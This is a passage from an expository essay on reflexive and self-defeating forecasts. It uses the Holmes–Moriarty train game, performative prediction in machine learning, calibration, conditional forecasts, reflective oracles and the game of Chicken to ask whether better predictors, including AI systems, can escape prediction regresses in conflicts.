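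The difference comes from the slope of R at the self-consistent forecast. For k = 2 the slope is about −0.5, so each revision roughly halves the remaining error and reverses its direction. For k = 10 it is about −2.4, so a small error more than doubles with each revision. The dividing line is a slope of −1, which this formula reaches at about k = 4. Both 0.53 and 0.57 are self-consistent forecasts, but only 0.53 is stable, meaning that repeated revision returns to it after a small disturbance.

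Buck confused these two properties when he discussed the 1954 theorem. He thought a correct public forecast was possible provided that the sequence of adjusted forecasts converged. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this an "admittedly tempting mistake". The theorem holds even if the sequence does not converge. When k = 10, a forecaster who knew R could solve R(q) = q and publish 0.57 without going through any of the failed forecasts.

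A cautious forecaster who doesn't know R could also do better than the table suggests. Suppose that, with k = 10, the forecaster moves only 30% of the way towards each observed frequency. Starting from 0.90, the next forecasts are 0.64, 0.57 and 0.57. The large swings come partly from the sharp response and partly from correcting the whole error at once. Gradual correction takes several rounds of publishing and observing, which are hard to get for a war, though easy if the men repeat their train journey every week.

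Instability can matter even when the forecaster publishes only once, because a sharp response magnifies small mistakes. With k = 100, the correct forecast is about 0.596. If the forecaster publishes 0.606 instead, Holmes gets off at Canterbury only 35% of the time, so an error of one percentage point in choosing the forecast makes it miss by about 25 points. Palacio-Vera describes a similar fragility in a 1964 model by Rothschild, in which a commodity's price responds to forecasts each period. With perfect public forecasts, the price settled in shrinking swings if the market was locally stable, but with imperfect forecasts it never reached equilibrium.

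#### More than one correct forecast

R falls as the forecast rises in the train game, but it rises in Merton's sketch of two nations that arm because they expect war. When R rises with the forecast, several forecasts can be self-consistent. Suppose that x is the published chance of war, and that the chance of war after both nations have read it is R(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−6(x − 0.5))). Forecasts of about 7%, 50% and about 93% would then all come true, the lowest because both sides relax and the highest because both sides arm.

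The forecast of 50% is unstable because repeated revision moves steadily away from it, without swinging back and forth. A forecaster who starts at 45% and keeps revising will end at 7%, while one who starts at 55% will end at 93%. Two forecasters with the same information and method could therefore reach opposite forecasts, each of which would be correct if published. Which of them publishes first would then affect the chance of peace.

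Palacio-Vera builds a model around this contrast. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. Everyone revises their expectations after being wrong. When a significant share of the group are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible if a correct private one is. The forecaster doesn't have to know how many people believe it, because, roughly, drivers who keep correcting their expectations will end up with the same trip time whether or not they trust the navigation service. When nearly everyone is a tracker, a forecast that everyone believes can come true even if no correct private forecast was possible, and the main obstacle is getting people to believe it.

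Holmes is a hermit in this sense, since he wants to be wherever Moriarty isn't, and Moriarty is a tracker. But Palacio-Vera's model has a very large number of people, none of whom can affect the result alone, and they learn from repeated mistakes. Two sides deciding whether to fight for the first time meet neither condition. The distinction between hermits and trackers seems to be the most useful part of the model here. Nations that arm because they expect others to arm are trackers, and their problem is more that a forecast of a very bad outcome can come true than that no forecast can.

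### When retraining converges

Machine learning researchers face the same problem whenever people react to a model's predictions. A company trains a model on past data and deploys it, the model's predictions change what people do, and the company retrains it on the new data. This is the trial-and-error procedure from the train game, except that the company adjusts a model's many parameters instead of a single published number.

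In this literature, a model is "performatively stable" if it is the best available model for the data that its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because the data give the company no reason to change the model, although a different model might do better on the data that it would produce. For a single published probability, performative stability is the same as self-consistency. The forecast of 0.57 with k = 10 is therefore performatively stable, even though repeated revision moves away from it.

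Perdomo and three colleagues, including Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, proved in 2020 that retraining converges under a condition on three quantities:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, or how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- γ measures how strongly the loss, which is the penalty for bad predictions, curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values.
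- β measures how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change by one unit.

If ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a unique performatively stable model. This condition means that people's reaction to a change in the model must be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so a ratio of one half at least halves it. Retraining may fail to converge if people react too strongly or if the loss lacks the required curvature or smoothness.

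In the train forecast, ε is the steepest slope of R, ignoring its sign. If the forecaster tries to minimise the squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. For the formula above, ε is k/4. It is 0.5 when k = 2, so the theorem guarantees what the table shows, but it is 2.5 when k = 10, so the theorem no longer applies. In the original game, R drops from 1 to 0 at a single point, so no value of ε is large enough to bound its slope. The two-nation example also does not meet the condition, because its steepest slope is 1.5, which is why it can have three self-consistent forecasts.

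The 1954 theorem of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon assumes only that people's reactions change continuously with the forecast, and it proves only that a correct forecast exists. The 2020 theorem makes the stronger assumption that people don't react too sharply to changes in the forecast, but it also gives a way to find a correct forecast without knowing their response in advance. Enemies seem especially likely to violate that assumption, because a small change in the forecast odds of an attack could lead a frightened government to strike first instead of waiting.

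### Forecasting when the response jumps

Perdomo has since shown that R need not be continuous if the forecaster may choose at random among several numbers to publish and has to be right only on average over many cases. The forecasts must be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the events given a probability of 30% should happen. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can get arbitrarily close to calibration for any R, without knowing R beforehand.

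One of the algorithms he uses relies on the forecaster's record. Before each new case, it considers possible forecasts and, for each one, adds up its past errors, giving more weight to similar cases in which it published similar numbers. It publishes a number for which this weighted sum is zero, meaning that its past errors near that number cancel out. If there is no such number, it publishes 1 if its forecasts have been too low everywhere and 0 if they have been too high. The intermediate value theorem applies here again, but the function that must be continuous is now the weighted sum of errors, which the forecaster can make continuous by its choice of weights, even if R is discontinuous.

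After n cases, the forecaster has used n slightly different forecasting rules. To make a final forecast, it picks one at random. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many cases.

#### Calibrated and uninformative

Calibration is a weak guarantee, because forecasts can be right on average even when each one is wrong. In Perdomo's example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between publishing 50% and a number just above 50%. The event then happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and about 49% of the time after the second, which averages to 50%.

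That forecaster is almost perfectly calibrated, but it always publishes about 50% and the event always has about a 50% chance of happening, so the forecasts explain none of the variation in what happens. Insisting on calibration has given it nearly the worst accuracy available, with an average squared error of about 0.25. If it had published 0% every time, the event would have happened only 1% of the time. The forecasts would have been slightly too low, but the average squared error would have been only 0.01.

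Whether the forecasts appear calibrated also depends partly on how one checks them. A reader who treats 50% and 50.01% as different forecasts will find that the event happens too often after one and too rarely after the other. Perdomo's guarantee covers only tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike.

In the train game this would be a serious weakness. The forecaster could publish 0.59 with probability 60% and 0.61 with probability 40%. Moriarty would respond to 0.59 by going to Dover and to 0.61 by stopping at Canterbury, so over many trips Holmes would get off at Canterbury 60% of the time, and an auditor who rounded the forecasts to one decimal place would find nothing wrong. But Moriarty has no reason to round. Once he noticed that Holmes was always at Canterbury when the forecast was 0.59, he would go there, and Holmes would have to change his response. The case-by-case version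 of the algorithm can stay calibrated even against an opponent who sees each forecast and tries to spoil the record, though this protects the forecaster's reputation more than it helps anyone work out where Holmes will be.

#### A war that happens once

Calibration is also hard to apply to a single war. A 20% forecast of war may have been the best one available whether or not war breaks out. Self-consistency makes sense for a single case if R(x) is the probability that a well-informed observer would give to war once both sides had read x, but the outcome could not confirm that a forecast was self-consistent.

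Readers would have to judge the forecaster by its record on other questions. A long record of calibrated forecasts about elections and prices is some evidence of skill, but it shows only that the forecaster understands how voters and traders react. Perdomo uses a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires forecasts to match outcomes within chosen groups of cases as well as overall. Wars could be one such group, but the guarantee weights each group's error by how often the group comes up. If the permitted error is 0.01 and one forecast in a thousand is about war, the forecaster could give a probability of zero to every war that went on to happen and still meet the standard.

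Calibration could be more informative if the forecaster also issued many forecasts about smaller events between the same two sides, such as border incidents, sanctions or cyberattacks. These would at least test whether the forecaster understood how the two sides respond to its forecasts, though both might respond quite differently to a forecast about war.

### Conditional forecasts

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, suggest changing the question. Their main example is a simplified epidemic in which officials impose social distancing if the published chance of many Covid-19 cases is above one half, and there are many cases if and only if they don't impose it. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many. As in the train game, no published probability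 can be right, because R jumps from above the diagonal to below it without touching it.

Suppose the forecaster instead publishes two probabilities of many cases, 100% without distancing and zero with it. The officials read this and impose distancing, few cases follow, and the forecast is correct. Publication has changed what the officials do, but not what would follow from either choice. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does something similar when it publishes expected temperatures for several emissions scenarios. Governments may read the report and cut emissions, which changes how likely each scenario is but doesn't make the temperature forecast for any of them wrong.

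This works because the target of the forecast is the probability of the outcome given the action, which is the same whatever the forecaster publishes. Boeken and colleagues call such a target "forecast-invariant". A target is forecast-invariant if, for example, the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and the action and the outcome have no hidden common cause.

The first requirement would fail if a frightening forecast also led people to stay at home before officials had decided anything, because there would then be fewer cases than the forecaster expected without distancing. The forecaster can fix this by including people's own precautions in the condition, as in "if officials do nothing and people go out as usual".

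Publishing a conditional forecast can also make it wrong by changing which towns adopt a policy, even if the policy works as well as before in every town. Suppose officials impose distancing only in towns with severe outbreaks, which they identify from hospital reports the forecaster can't see. Those towns have a 60% chance of many cases even with distancing, so the forecaster, relying on past records, publishes 60% as the chance for towns with distancing. If the forecast then leads officials to impose distancing in an equal number of towns with mild outbreaks, where the chance is only 20%, the figure for all towns with distancing falls to 40%.

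The paper proves that a forecaster who knows only which things can affect which can be sure a correct conditional forecast exists only if that structure blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome except the one through the stated action. Otherwise, some set of probabilities that fits the structure leaves no correct conditional forecast to publish. A forecaster who knows more than the structure may still find one, just as some marginal forecasts (forecasts with no condition attached) are self-consistent.

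Once the officials have imposed distancing, nobody finds out what would have happened without it. Boeken and colleagues therefore separate "observational" correctness, which covers the actions that might actually follow publication, from "counterfactual" correctness, which covers the other actions. The forecast of what would happen without distancing may be the one that persuaded the officials to impose it, and the usual scoring rules can reward the forecaster for getting that forecast wrong.

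#### What conditions can do in a conflict

Both sides in a conflict read the forecast, whereas in the epidemic only the officials do. Suppose a forecaster announces a 30% chance of war within a month if the northern side mobilises. The condition covers only what the north does, so the forecast can still affect whether war breaks out by changing what the south does. After reading it, the south may decide to strike first or to make an offer.

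The forecaster can prevent this by adding the south's response to the condition. Doing so makes the forecast safer to publish but leaves less for it to predict. Whether there is a war depends mostly on what the two sides decide, so a condition that specifies all their decisions more or less settles whether they fight. The forecast can still predict what would follow from fighting, such as how long the war would last, how many people would die and who would win. These predictions are useful, and publishing them need not make them false, as long as the condition also specifies any preparations readers might make in response.

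The train game already includes conditional forecasts of this kind. If both men get off at Dover, Holmes dies, and if Holmes gets there alone, he leaves the country. These forecasts stay true when both men read them, but neither man can learn from them where the other will get off.

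## Whether a better predictor can escape the regress

Game theory gives each man in the train game odds for choosing each station because neither can foresee the other's choice. If Moriarty could foresee Holmes's choice, he would go to the same station and get 100 every time, instead of averaging 40. Holmes can bring Moriarty's average back down to 40 by tossing a coin weighted to send him to Dover 40% of the time, as long as Moriarty can't foresee how it lands.

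### What foresight is worth

Most predictors fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose Holmes still goes to Dover 40% of the time, but Moriarty has a method that names Holmes's station correctly with probability a, whichever station it is. When Holmes goes to Dover, Moriarty gets 100 if the method is right and −50 if it is wrong. When Holmes gets off at Canterbury, Moriarty gets 100 or 0. If he always follows the method, his average payoff is

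0.4 × [100a − 50(1 − a)] + 0.6 × 100a = 120a − 20.

A method that is right half the time gives Moriarty an expected payoff of 40, which he could get without it. One that is right 60% of the time gives him 52, and a perfect one gives him 100. To be right more than half the time, he has to observe something connected with Holmes's choice, which he can't do if Holmes chooses by an unpredictable coin.

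Holmes can also reduce Moriarty's advantage without finding out how Moriarty predicts his choices. If Holmes knows that the method is right 60% of the time, he can go to Dover on half of his journeys instead of 40%. Moriarty's best average then falls from 52 to 50.

If the men repeat the journey every week, choosing Dover with the right overall frequency is not enough to protect Holmes. Suppose he never goes to Dover twice running, and after a week at Canterbury he goes to Dover two times out of three. He still goes to Dover 40% of the time, which is the right frequency. But if Moriarty notices the pattern, he can wait at Canterbury the week after every Dover trip and get 100 every time. In the other weeks he goes to Dover and averages about 67. His overall average is 80, twice the value of the game.

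The coin only has to be unpredictable to the opponent, and only until he has committed himself. Tossing it in a closed compartment is good enough if the opponent is a man on a train. It might be harder to hide the result from an AI system with access to Holmes's computer. Many random number programs calculate their output from a starting value, and anyone who knows the program and the starting value can calculate it too. But an opponent who does this is spying on the draw rather than forecasting it, so better security would help Holmes more than choosing better odds.

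### How predictable people are

People who try to be random without a coin usually leave patterns. In the 1950s, D. W. Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine to play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The machine recorded whether its opponent had won each of the last two rounds and whether he had changed his choice between them. It then predicted his next choice from what he had done before in the same situation, and chose at random when it had found no pattern. Against visitors and staff, it won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, about 53%. This edge is small, but far too large to be luck over that many rounds. A method this accurate would raise Moriarty's average from 40 to about 44. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler machine on the same principle, and it beat Hagelbarger's when the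 two machines played each other.

People who make such choices for a living do better. *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) examined serves to the receiver's left and right in ten professional tennis matches. Servers won points about equally often on either side, as they should in equilibrium, since otherwise they would gain by using the better side more. But they switched sides more often than they would have by chance, which is a milder version of Holmes's mistake in the weekly game.

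Penalty kicks come even closer. *Professionals Play Minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) studied 1,417 of them. Kickers scored about 94% of the time when the goalkeeper dived the wrong way. When he dived the right way, they scored 58% of the time on their weaker side and 70% on their stronger side. In the equilibrium calculated from these rates, kickers shoot to their weaker side 39% of the time, and they did so 40% of the time. Their choices also depended little on their previous ones. A goalkeeper who could foresee every shot would cut the scoring rate from about 80% to 65%, but past kicks give him little help in predicting the next one.

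Computers have become better at predicting people who aren't trying to be unpredictable. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all of the experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did. Few of those people had any reason to hide their next choice, so the result doesn't show how well Centaur would predict someone who is trying to be unpredictable, such as a penalty taker.

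A government deciding whether to attack has a strong reason to hide its choice, but it has had much less practice at this than a penalty taker. It also has to mobilise troops, consult allies and argue about its plans, and an opponent may be able to observe all of this. An AI system that predicted human governments would probably gain most from such evidence. It is less clear how predictable the AI side would be in return. It could randomise more easily than a cabinet could, but an opponent who obtained a copy of the system could run it many times and see what it chose.

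### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have approached the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and 0.101 for the best AI model it had tested. A linear extrapolation has the models catching up around the end of 2026, so newer models may already have changed the ranking.

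A good score on a benchmark such as ForecastBench is little evidence that a system can make accurate forecasts when people react to them. Many of ForecastBench's questions are about share prices, economic statistics or the weather, and those about human decisions seldom involve people who will read the forecast first. A system could become much better than any human at these questions and still be unable to predict where Holmes will leave the train, because Holmes would read the forecast and change his plans. Testing for that ability would require opponents who know the forecast and want it to fail.

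### Two predictors facing each other

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Scriven considered what happens when both sides are equally good at predicting. A predictor tries to forecast what an avoider will do, and the avoider tries to do something else. Even if the predictor keeps the forecast private, the avoider has the same information and the same ability to calculate, so he can work out the forecast and make it wrong by doing the opposite.

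Scriven thought this showed that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle. According to the publisher's summary of *Scriven on human unpredictability*, a 1966 reply by Lewis and Richardson reprinted in 2009, Scriven's conclusion was not supposed to depend on randomness in physics or gaps in the predictor's knowledge.

Lewis and Richardson replied that the argument depends on a hidden premise that both men have time to finish their calculations. To work out what the avoider will do, the predictor has to reproduce the avoider's calculation about the predictor. Suppose, to simplify, that reproducing someone's reasoning always takes more steps than the reasoning itself. Each man can then finish only if he can take more steps than the other, so either could finish, but not both.

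Scriven could say that a predictor with enough time would foresee any given avoider's choice, and that an avoider with enough time would work out any given predictor's forecast. His mistake was to assume that both could have enough time at once. On this reading, prediction fails because calculation is limited, and human behaviour has no special immunity to prediction.

A better predictor can escape the regress, at least against an opponent who doesn't randomise. If Moriarty can calculate much further than Holmes, he can follow Holmes's reasoning to the end and be waiting at the right station. In the original regress, being cleverer was no use to Holmes unless he knew where Moriarty would stop reasoning, and a large enough lead in calculation provides that knowledge. But the advantage depends on being ahead, so it would disappear if both sides bought the same AI system. It would also disappear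 if Holmes noticed that he was behind and chose his station by tossing a coin.

#### A device that defeats any public prediction

If the forecast is public, the avoider needs no intelligence to prove it wrong. *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2023) describes a box with a red bulb, a green bulb and a button of each colour. A predictor who knows every fact about the universe must forecast which bulb will light and press the button of that colour. Each button is wired to light the bulb of the other colour, so the forecast is always wrong.

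Syrakos seems right to reject the claim, made by some philosophers, that such devices show even a fully deterministic universe to be unpredictable. The predictor can know that it will press the green button and that the red bulb will then light. It can't convey this by pressing the red button, because doing so would make the prediction false. The box has no self-consistent public forecast, in the sense used for the train game, but a predictor could write the correct answer on a piece of paper that doesn't affect the box.

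#### Programs that read each other

Two AI systems might be able to inspect each other's code, but this would not guarantee that they could predict each other. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) explain why, using two deterministic programs that play matching pennies with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of each other's code. If each program simply runs the other to see what it will do, it ends up running a copy of itself running the other, and neither ever finishes.

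A cleverer method than simulation can't remove the problem. Suppose a program could read any opponent's code and always return a best reply. If Holmes and Moriarty both used it, each would choose a definite station that was a best reply to the other's, but the train game has no such pair of stations. So no such program can exist, however fast the computer. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the economist Ken Binmore's point that a machine can't "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

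Koppl and Rosser (2002), in *All That I Have to Say Has Already Crossed Your Mind*, applied these limits of computation to the Holmes–Moriarty problem. The limits apply to a predictor that must always give a definite answer and must succeed against every possible program, including one as capable as itself. They don't prevent a program from predicting most opponents, or from predicting one much simpler than itself.

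A stronger kind of computer would not escape the regress either. A "halting oracle" is a hypothetical device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever finish, which no ordinary program can do. A player with one could predict an ordinary program. But Fallenstein and colleagues point out that if both players had one, neither could in general predict the other, because the halting oracle answers questions only about programs that don't use it.

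### Learning from past moves

Players who can't read each other's code might still learn from experience. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that two players who meet repeatedly can do this. Each starts with beliefs about the strategies the other might be using, updates them by the ordinary rules of probability and always does what is best given those beliefs. If each player's beliefs give a positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent is actually using, the players eventually learn to predict each other. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a "grain of truth".

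John Nachbar argued in 1997 that a player who begins with an open mind may still be unable to learn to predict his opponent. Foster and Young (2001) illustrate his objection with matching pennies in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, and it applies equally well to the weekly train journey. Suppose each man believes that the other tosses a weighted coin every week, and is open-minded about the weight. After a few months, Moriarty's best estimate is that Holmes goes to Dover, say, 43% of the time. Dover is then better for Moriarty, so he goes there for certain. Holmes likewise goes for certain to whichever station looks better to him. Each is therefore sure that his opponent is tossing a coin when neither is, and no amount of evidence about the coin's weight can correct this mistake.

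Making the beliefs broader doesn't automatically help, because broader beliefs lead to more complicated best replies, which may again fall outside the beliefs. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, set out the conditions of Nachbar's result. It concerns repeated games like the train game, in which no choice is always at least as good as the others and a player would gain by seeing the opponent's move first. In such games no set of strategies can have all of these properties:

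- The players learn to predict each other if both use strategies from the set.
- The set still contains a strategy after simple changes to it, such as swapping the names of the stations.
- For every strategy in the set that randomises, the set also contains a definite one that always picks something the randomising strategy had a reasonable chance of picking.
- Each player can always find a nearly best reply within the set.

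None of these looks unreasonable. The third just means that players who think someone might toss coins also think someone might make the same sort of choices without a coin. Nachbar's result leaves open whether players with some less natural set of beliefs could do better.

#### Foster and Young's result

Foster and Young dropped the assumptions about beliefs and added a little uncertainty about payoffs instead. They let the players learn in any way and look as far ahead as they like.

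In one example, A and B play matching pennies once a day for snacks. If both choose heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both choose tails, B buys A a milkshake. If their choices differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows exactly how much the other likes each snack. Over the first ten days, B alternates between tails and heads, starting with tails, so A expects tails on day eleven and plans to choose tails too. But if B is a good predictor, she foresees this and chooses heads, so A's prediction fails.

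For both players to predict well, at least one of them has to randomise. A rational player randomises only if both choices look exactly equally good, and uncertainty about payoffs makes an exact tie almost impossible. In the train game, suppose Moriarty has a private liking for Dover worth 0.7. He is indifferent only if he thinks Holmes will go there with a probability of exactly 39.72%. Only finitely many histories can precede any given week, so his learning rule can produce only finitely many forecasts for that week. A liking drawn at random from a continuous range has zero chance of making him indifferent at any of those forecasts. So he always has a strict preference, as does Holmes, and neither randomises.

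This argument covers players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young's proof extends it to players who care about the future, which takes more work because such players might use complicated conditional plans. The theorem assumes that:

1. Two players repeat a zero-sum game forever, and every equilibrium of the game requires both of them to mix over all their choices.
2. Small random amounts, drawn once before the first round, alter the payoffs. Each player knows his own payoffs and only the distribution of the other's.
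3. Both are perfectly rational, and they learn about each other only from the moves they observe.

Then for almost all payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near an equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their forecasts goes to zero, so occasional mistakes are allowed. An early manuscript of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* claimed that someone makes a bad prediction in "almost every time period". The published abstract weakens this to "a positive fraction of the time", which fits the theorem better.

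Even ideal beliefs don't let a predictor escape the regress. Foster and Young consider players whose forecasts are correct averages over all the opponents they might be facing, given what those opponents have done so far. Such forecasts can approach the equilibrium odds and still be wrong about almost every individual opponent. For example, a forecaster could correctly say that people in Holmes's position go to Dover 40% of the time, even though this particular Holmes was certain to get off at Canterbury.

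#### How much this rules out

The proof depends heavily on the demand for perfect rationality. On a scale where killing Holmes is worth 100 points, if Moriarty's liking for Dover is worth 0.7 and the forecast is exactly 40%, he gives up less than one point by going to Canterbury instead. A perfectly rational player never gives up even that much, but a player who ignored very small differences could toss a coin, and the proof wouldn't apply to him.

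The third assumption, that each side learns only from the other's past moves, matters more for AI systems. The theorem doesn't cover intelligence services that can read an opponent's letters, or an AI that its opponents can copy and examine. It does suggest that two sides who only watch each other's behaviour could keep misjudging each other, however good their statistics were.

The theorem also concerns the players, not outside observers. Foster and Young mention fictitious play, a simple learning rule in which each player assumes that the other will choose each option as often as he has in the past, and chooses the best reply. In games like matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of the players' choices approach the equilibrium odds, even though the players may predict each other badly in every round. An outside forecaster could therefore accurately predict how often each option is chosen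 while the players were still surprising each other, at least until the players started to read the forecasts.

### Machines that predict each other consistently

Fallenstein and colleagues found a way for two programs to predict each other without contradiction. They imagine a device called a reflective oracle that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" Unlike a halting oracle, it can answer questions about programs that consult it. If the true probability is above p, it must answer yes, and if it is below p, it must answer no. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with whatever odds keep all its answers consistent.

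The exception for ties deals with the paradoxes. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Neither definite answer can be correct. But if the oracle answers yes half the time and no half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

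#### The train game with an oracle

Moriarty can use such an oracle to choose a station. Rescale his payoffs to run from 0 to 1, so that 100 becomes 1, −50 becomes 0 and a payoff of 0 becomes one third. This changes nothing about his preferences. He then writes a small program that outputs 1 with probability

(D − C + 1)/2,

where D is his payoff from going to Dover and C is his payoff from Canterbury, given what Holmes does. On average this is above one half when Dover is better for him and below it when Canterbury is better. Moriarty asks the oracle whether the program's chance of outputting 1 is above one half, and goes to Dover if it says yes.

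If Holmes goes to Dover with probability p, the program outputs 1 with probability 1/6 + 5p/6. At p = 0.4 this is exactly one half, so the oracle may answer Moriarty at random. Holmes consults the same oracle about a similar program, which outputs 1 with probability one half only if Moriarty goes to Dover 60% of the time. In the only set of answers consistent for both men, Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 60% and Holmes with probability 40%.

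Fallenstein and colleagues proved in general that players who choose in this way play a Nash equilibrium if the oracle answers these questions correctly. This removes the old difficulty that neither man has a reason of his own to mix at the right rate. Each man only asks which station is better, and the oracle's coin tosses produce the right rates.

The oracle makes perfect prediction possible but doesn't help either man win. Moriarty learns the exact odds of each choice Holmes could make, yet his average payoff is still 40. He can't learn which answer Holmes got, because the oracle makes a new random draw for every question.

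#### Learning with an oracle

A reflective oracle also supplies the grain of truth that Nachbar thought would be hard to find. Wyeth and colleagues consider the set of all strategies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. This set includes every strategy an ordinary computer could follow, as well as the best replies of players who consider every strategy in the set possible. When players with these beliefs repeat a known game forever, they eventually come close to an equilibrium. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein published an earlier version of this work in 2016, but according to Wyeth and colleagues it did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

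Another result covers players who don't know the game or even that they have opponents. These players use Thompson sampling, which means they pick one hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely each seems, act on it for a while, and then pick again. The extra experimentation matters because players who always did what currently looked best might never discover that they were wrong.

These results don't contradict the impossibility theorems, because they don't satisfy all of the theorems' assumptions. The set of strategies fails Nachbar's third condition because it contains a strategy that works through a list of all programs, asking the oracle about a different one each round and doing the opposite of what that program would do. Every definite strategy is somewhere on the list, so none can imitate this one in every round. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply here because the payoffs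 can't vary by arbitrary amounts, and because the oracle is designed to influence the players' beliefs enough to make two choices exactly equal in value, which was almost impossible in Foster and Young's game.

#### One oracle for both sides

Nobody can build a reflective oracle exactly. Wyeth and colleagues show that a computer could approximate some of them as closely as one likes, but there would be no way to tell how close the approximation was. That may not matter much, since real predictors also have to stop calculating at some point. A bigger problem is that all the players must use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to see what could justify it, though they suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. For enemies, it seems to be among the hardest cases to justify.

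*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the approach to agents that are part of the world they predict, and proves that a suitable oracle exists for them. The agents' beliefs then cover worlds that contain other agents reasoning the same way. But the agents still consult a common oracle, and the extension doesn't explain how two hostile powers would come to share one.

A forecaster that both sides trusted could perhaps play part of this role, but each would have to believe the forecaster was not helping the other.

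Sharing an oracle matters even more in games with several equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that for any equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. Two oracles can therefore both be perfectly accurate and produce different outcomes, just as two different forecasts of war could each come true in the example of the nations that arm because they expect war. If each side consulted its own oracle, both could be following accurate advice, but for different equilibria.

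### When foresight is a disadvantage

In the train game, foresight can't hurt Moriarty even if Holmes knows about it, because Moriarty could always ignore what he foresaw, go to Dover 60% of the time and average a payoff of at least 40. Foresight can't hurt a player in any zero-sum game, but war is usually not zero-sum, so the result may not hold there.

In 1983 the political scientist Brams, in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, showed that foresight can harm the player who has it in the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each would like the other to swerve. In a crisis between two states, swerving corresponds to backing down. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first:

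| | B backs down | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs down** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A stands firm** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A can foresee B's choice, and B knows it. If B backs down, A will foresee this and stand firm, leaving B with 2. If B stands firm, A will foresee that too and back down to avoid the crash, which gives B 4. So B stands firm and A gets 2. A would have been better off if B had thought A couldn't predict anything.

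A's disadvantage comes from B knowing about A's foresight. If we treat the rankings as payoffs for illustration, the game without foresight has an equilibrium in which each side stands firm half the time and averages 2.5. If A secretly gains perfect foresight while B goes on choosing at random, A's average rises to 3, because A stands firm whenever B is about to back down and never crashes. Once B finds out, A's payoff falls to 2. A better predictor may therefore benefit from hiding its skill, which would be difficult for a system with a public forecasting record.

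Brams found that Chicken is one of six games with this feature, out of 78 distinct games in which two players each have two choices and strictly rank the four outcomes. The paradox is therefore uncommon among simple games, but Chicken is a standard model of crises between nuclear powers. Brams has argued, however, that another game fits the Cuban missile crisis better. He also suggested that different rules could protect the player who foresees the other's choice. If both sides can respond to each other after their first choices, B can no longer count on A giving way.

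A's loss may benefit everyone else. In the equilibrium without foresight, both sides stand firm a quarter of the time, which in a real crisis could mean war. This never happens when A has perfect foresight, whether or not B knows A has it. Imperfect foresight is more dangerous than perfect foresight. If A always acts on its forecast, B does better by standing firm as long as the forecast is right more than half the time. With a forecast that is right 90% of the time, A would then wrongly expect B to back down in one crisis out of ten, stand firm, and cause the collision both sides most wanted to avoid.

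If both sides in a standoff can foresee each other, the regress of the train game doesn't return. Two predictions are consistent, one in which A backs down and B stands firm, and one in which B backs down and A stands firm. In both cases, neither side would want to change its choice after reading the prediction. Better prediction doesn't favour either outcome, and each side has a reason to insist that the correct forecast is the one in which the other backs down.

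## Forecasting who would win, and bargaining on the forecast

Two sides in a standoff may never agree on which of them will back down, but they might agree on who would win if they fought. They could then divide what they are disputing roughly as a war would divide it, without fighting the war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the standard version of this argument. Because war destroys lives and resources, there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, and anyone who explains a war has to say what kept them from reaching it. Goldstein applies the argument to AI and humanity.

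### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the war destroys a fraction d of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. On average, fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B.

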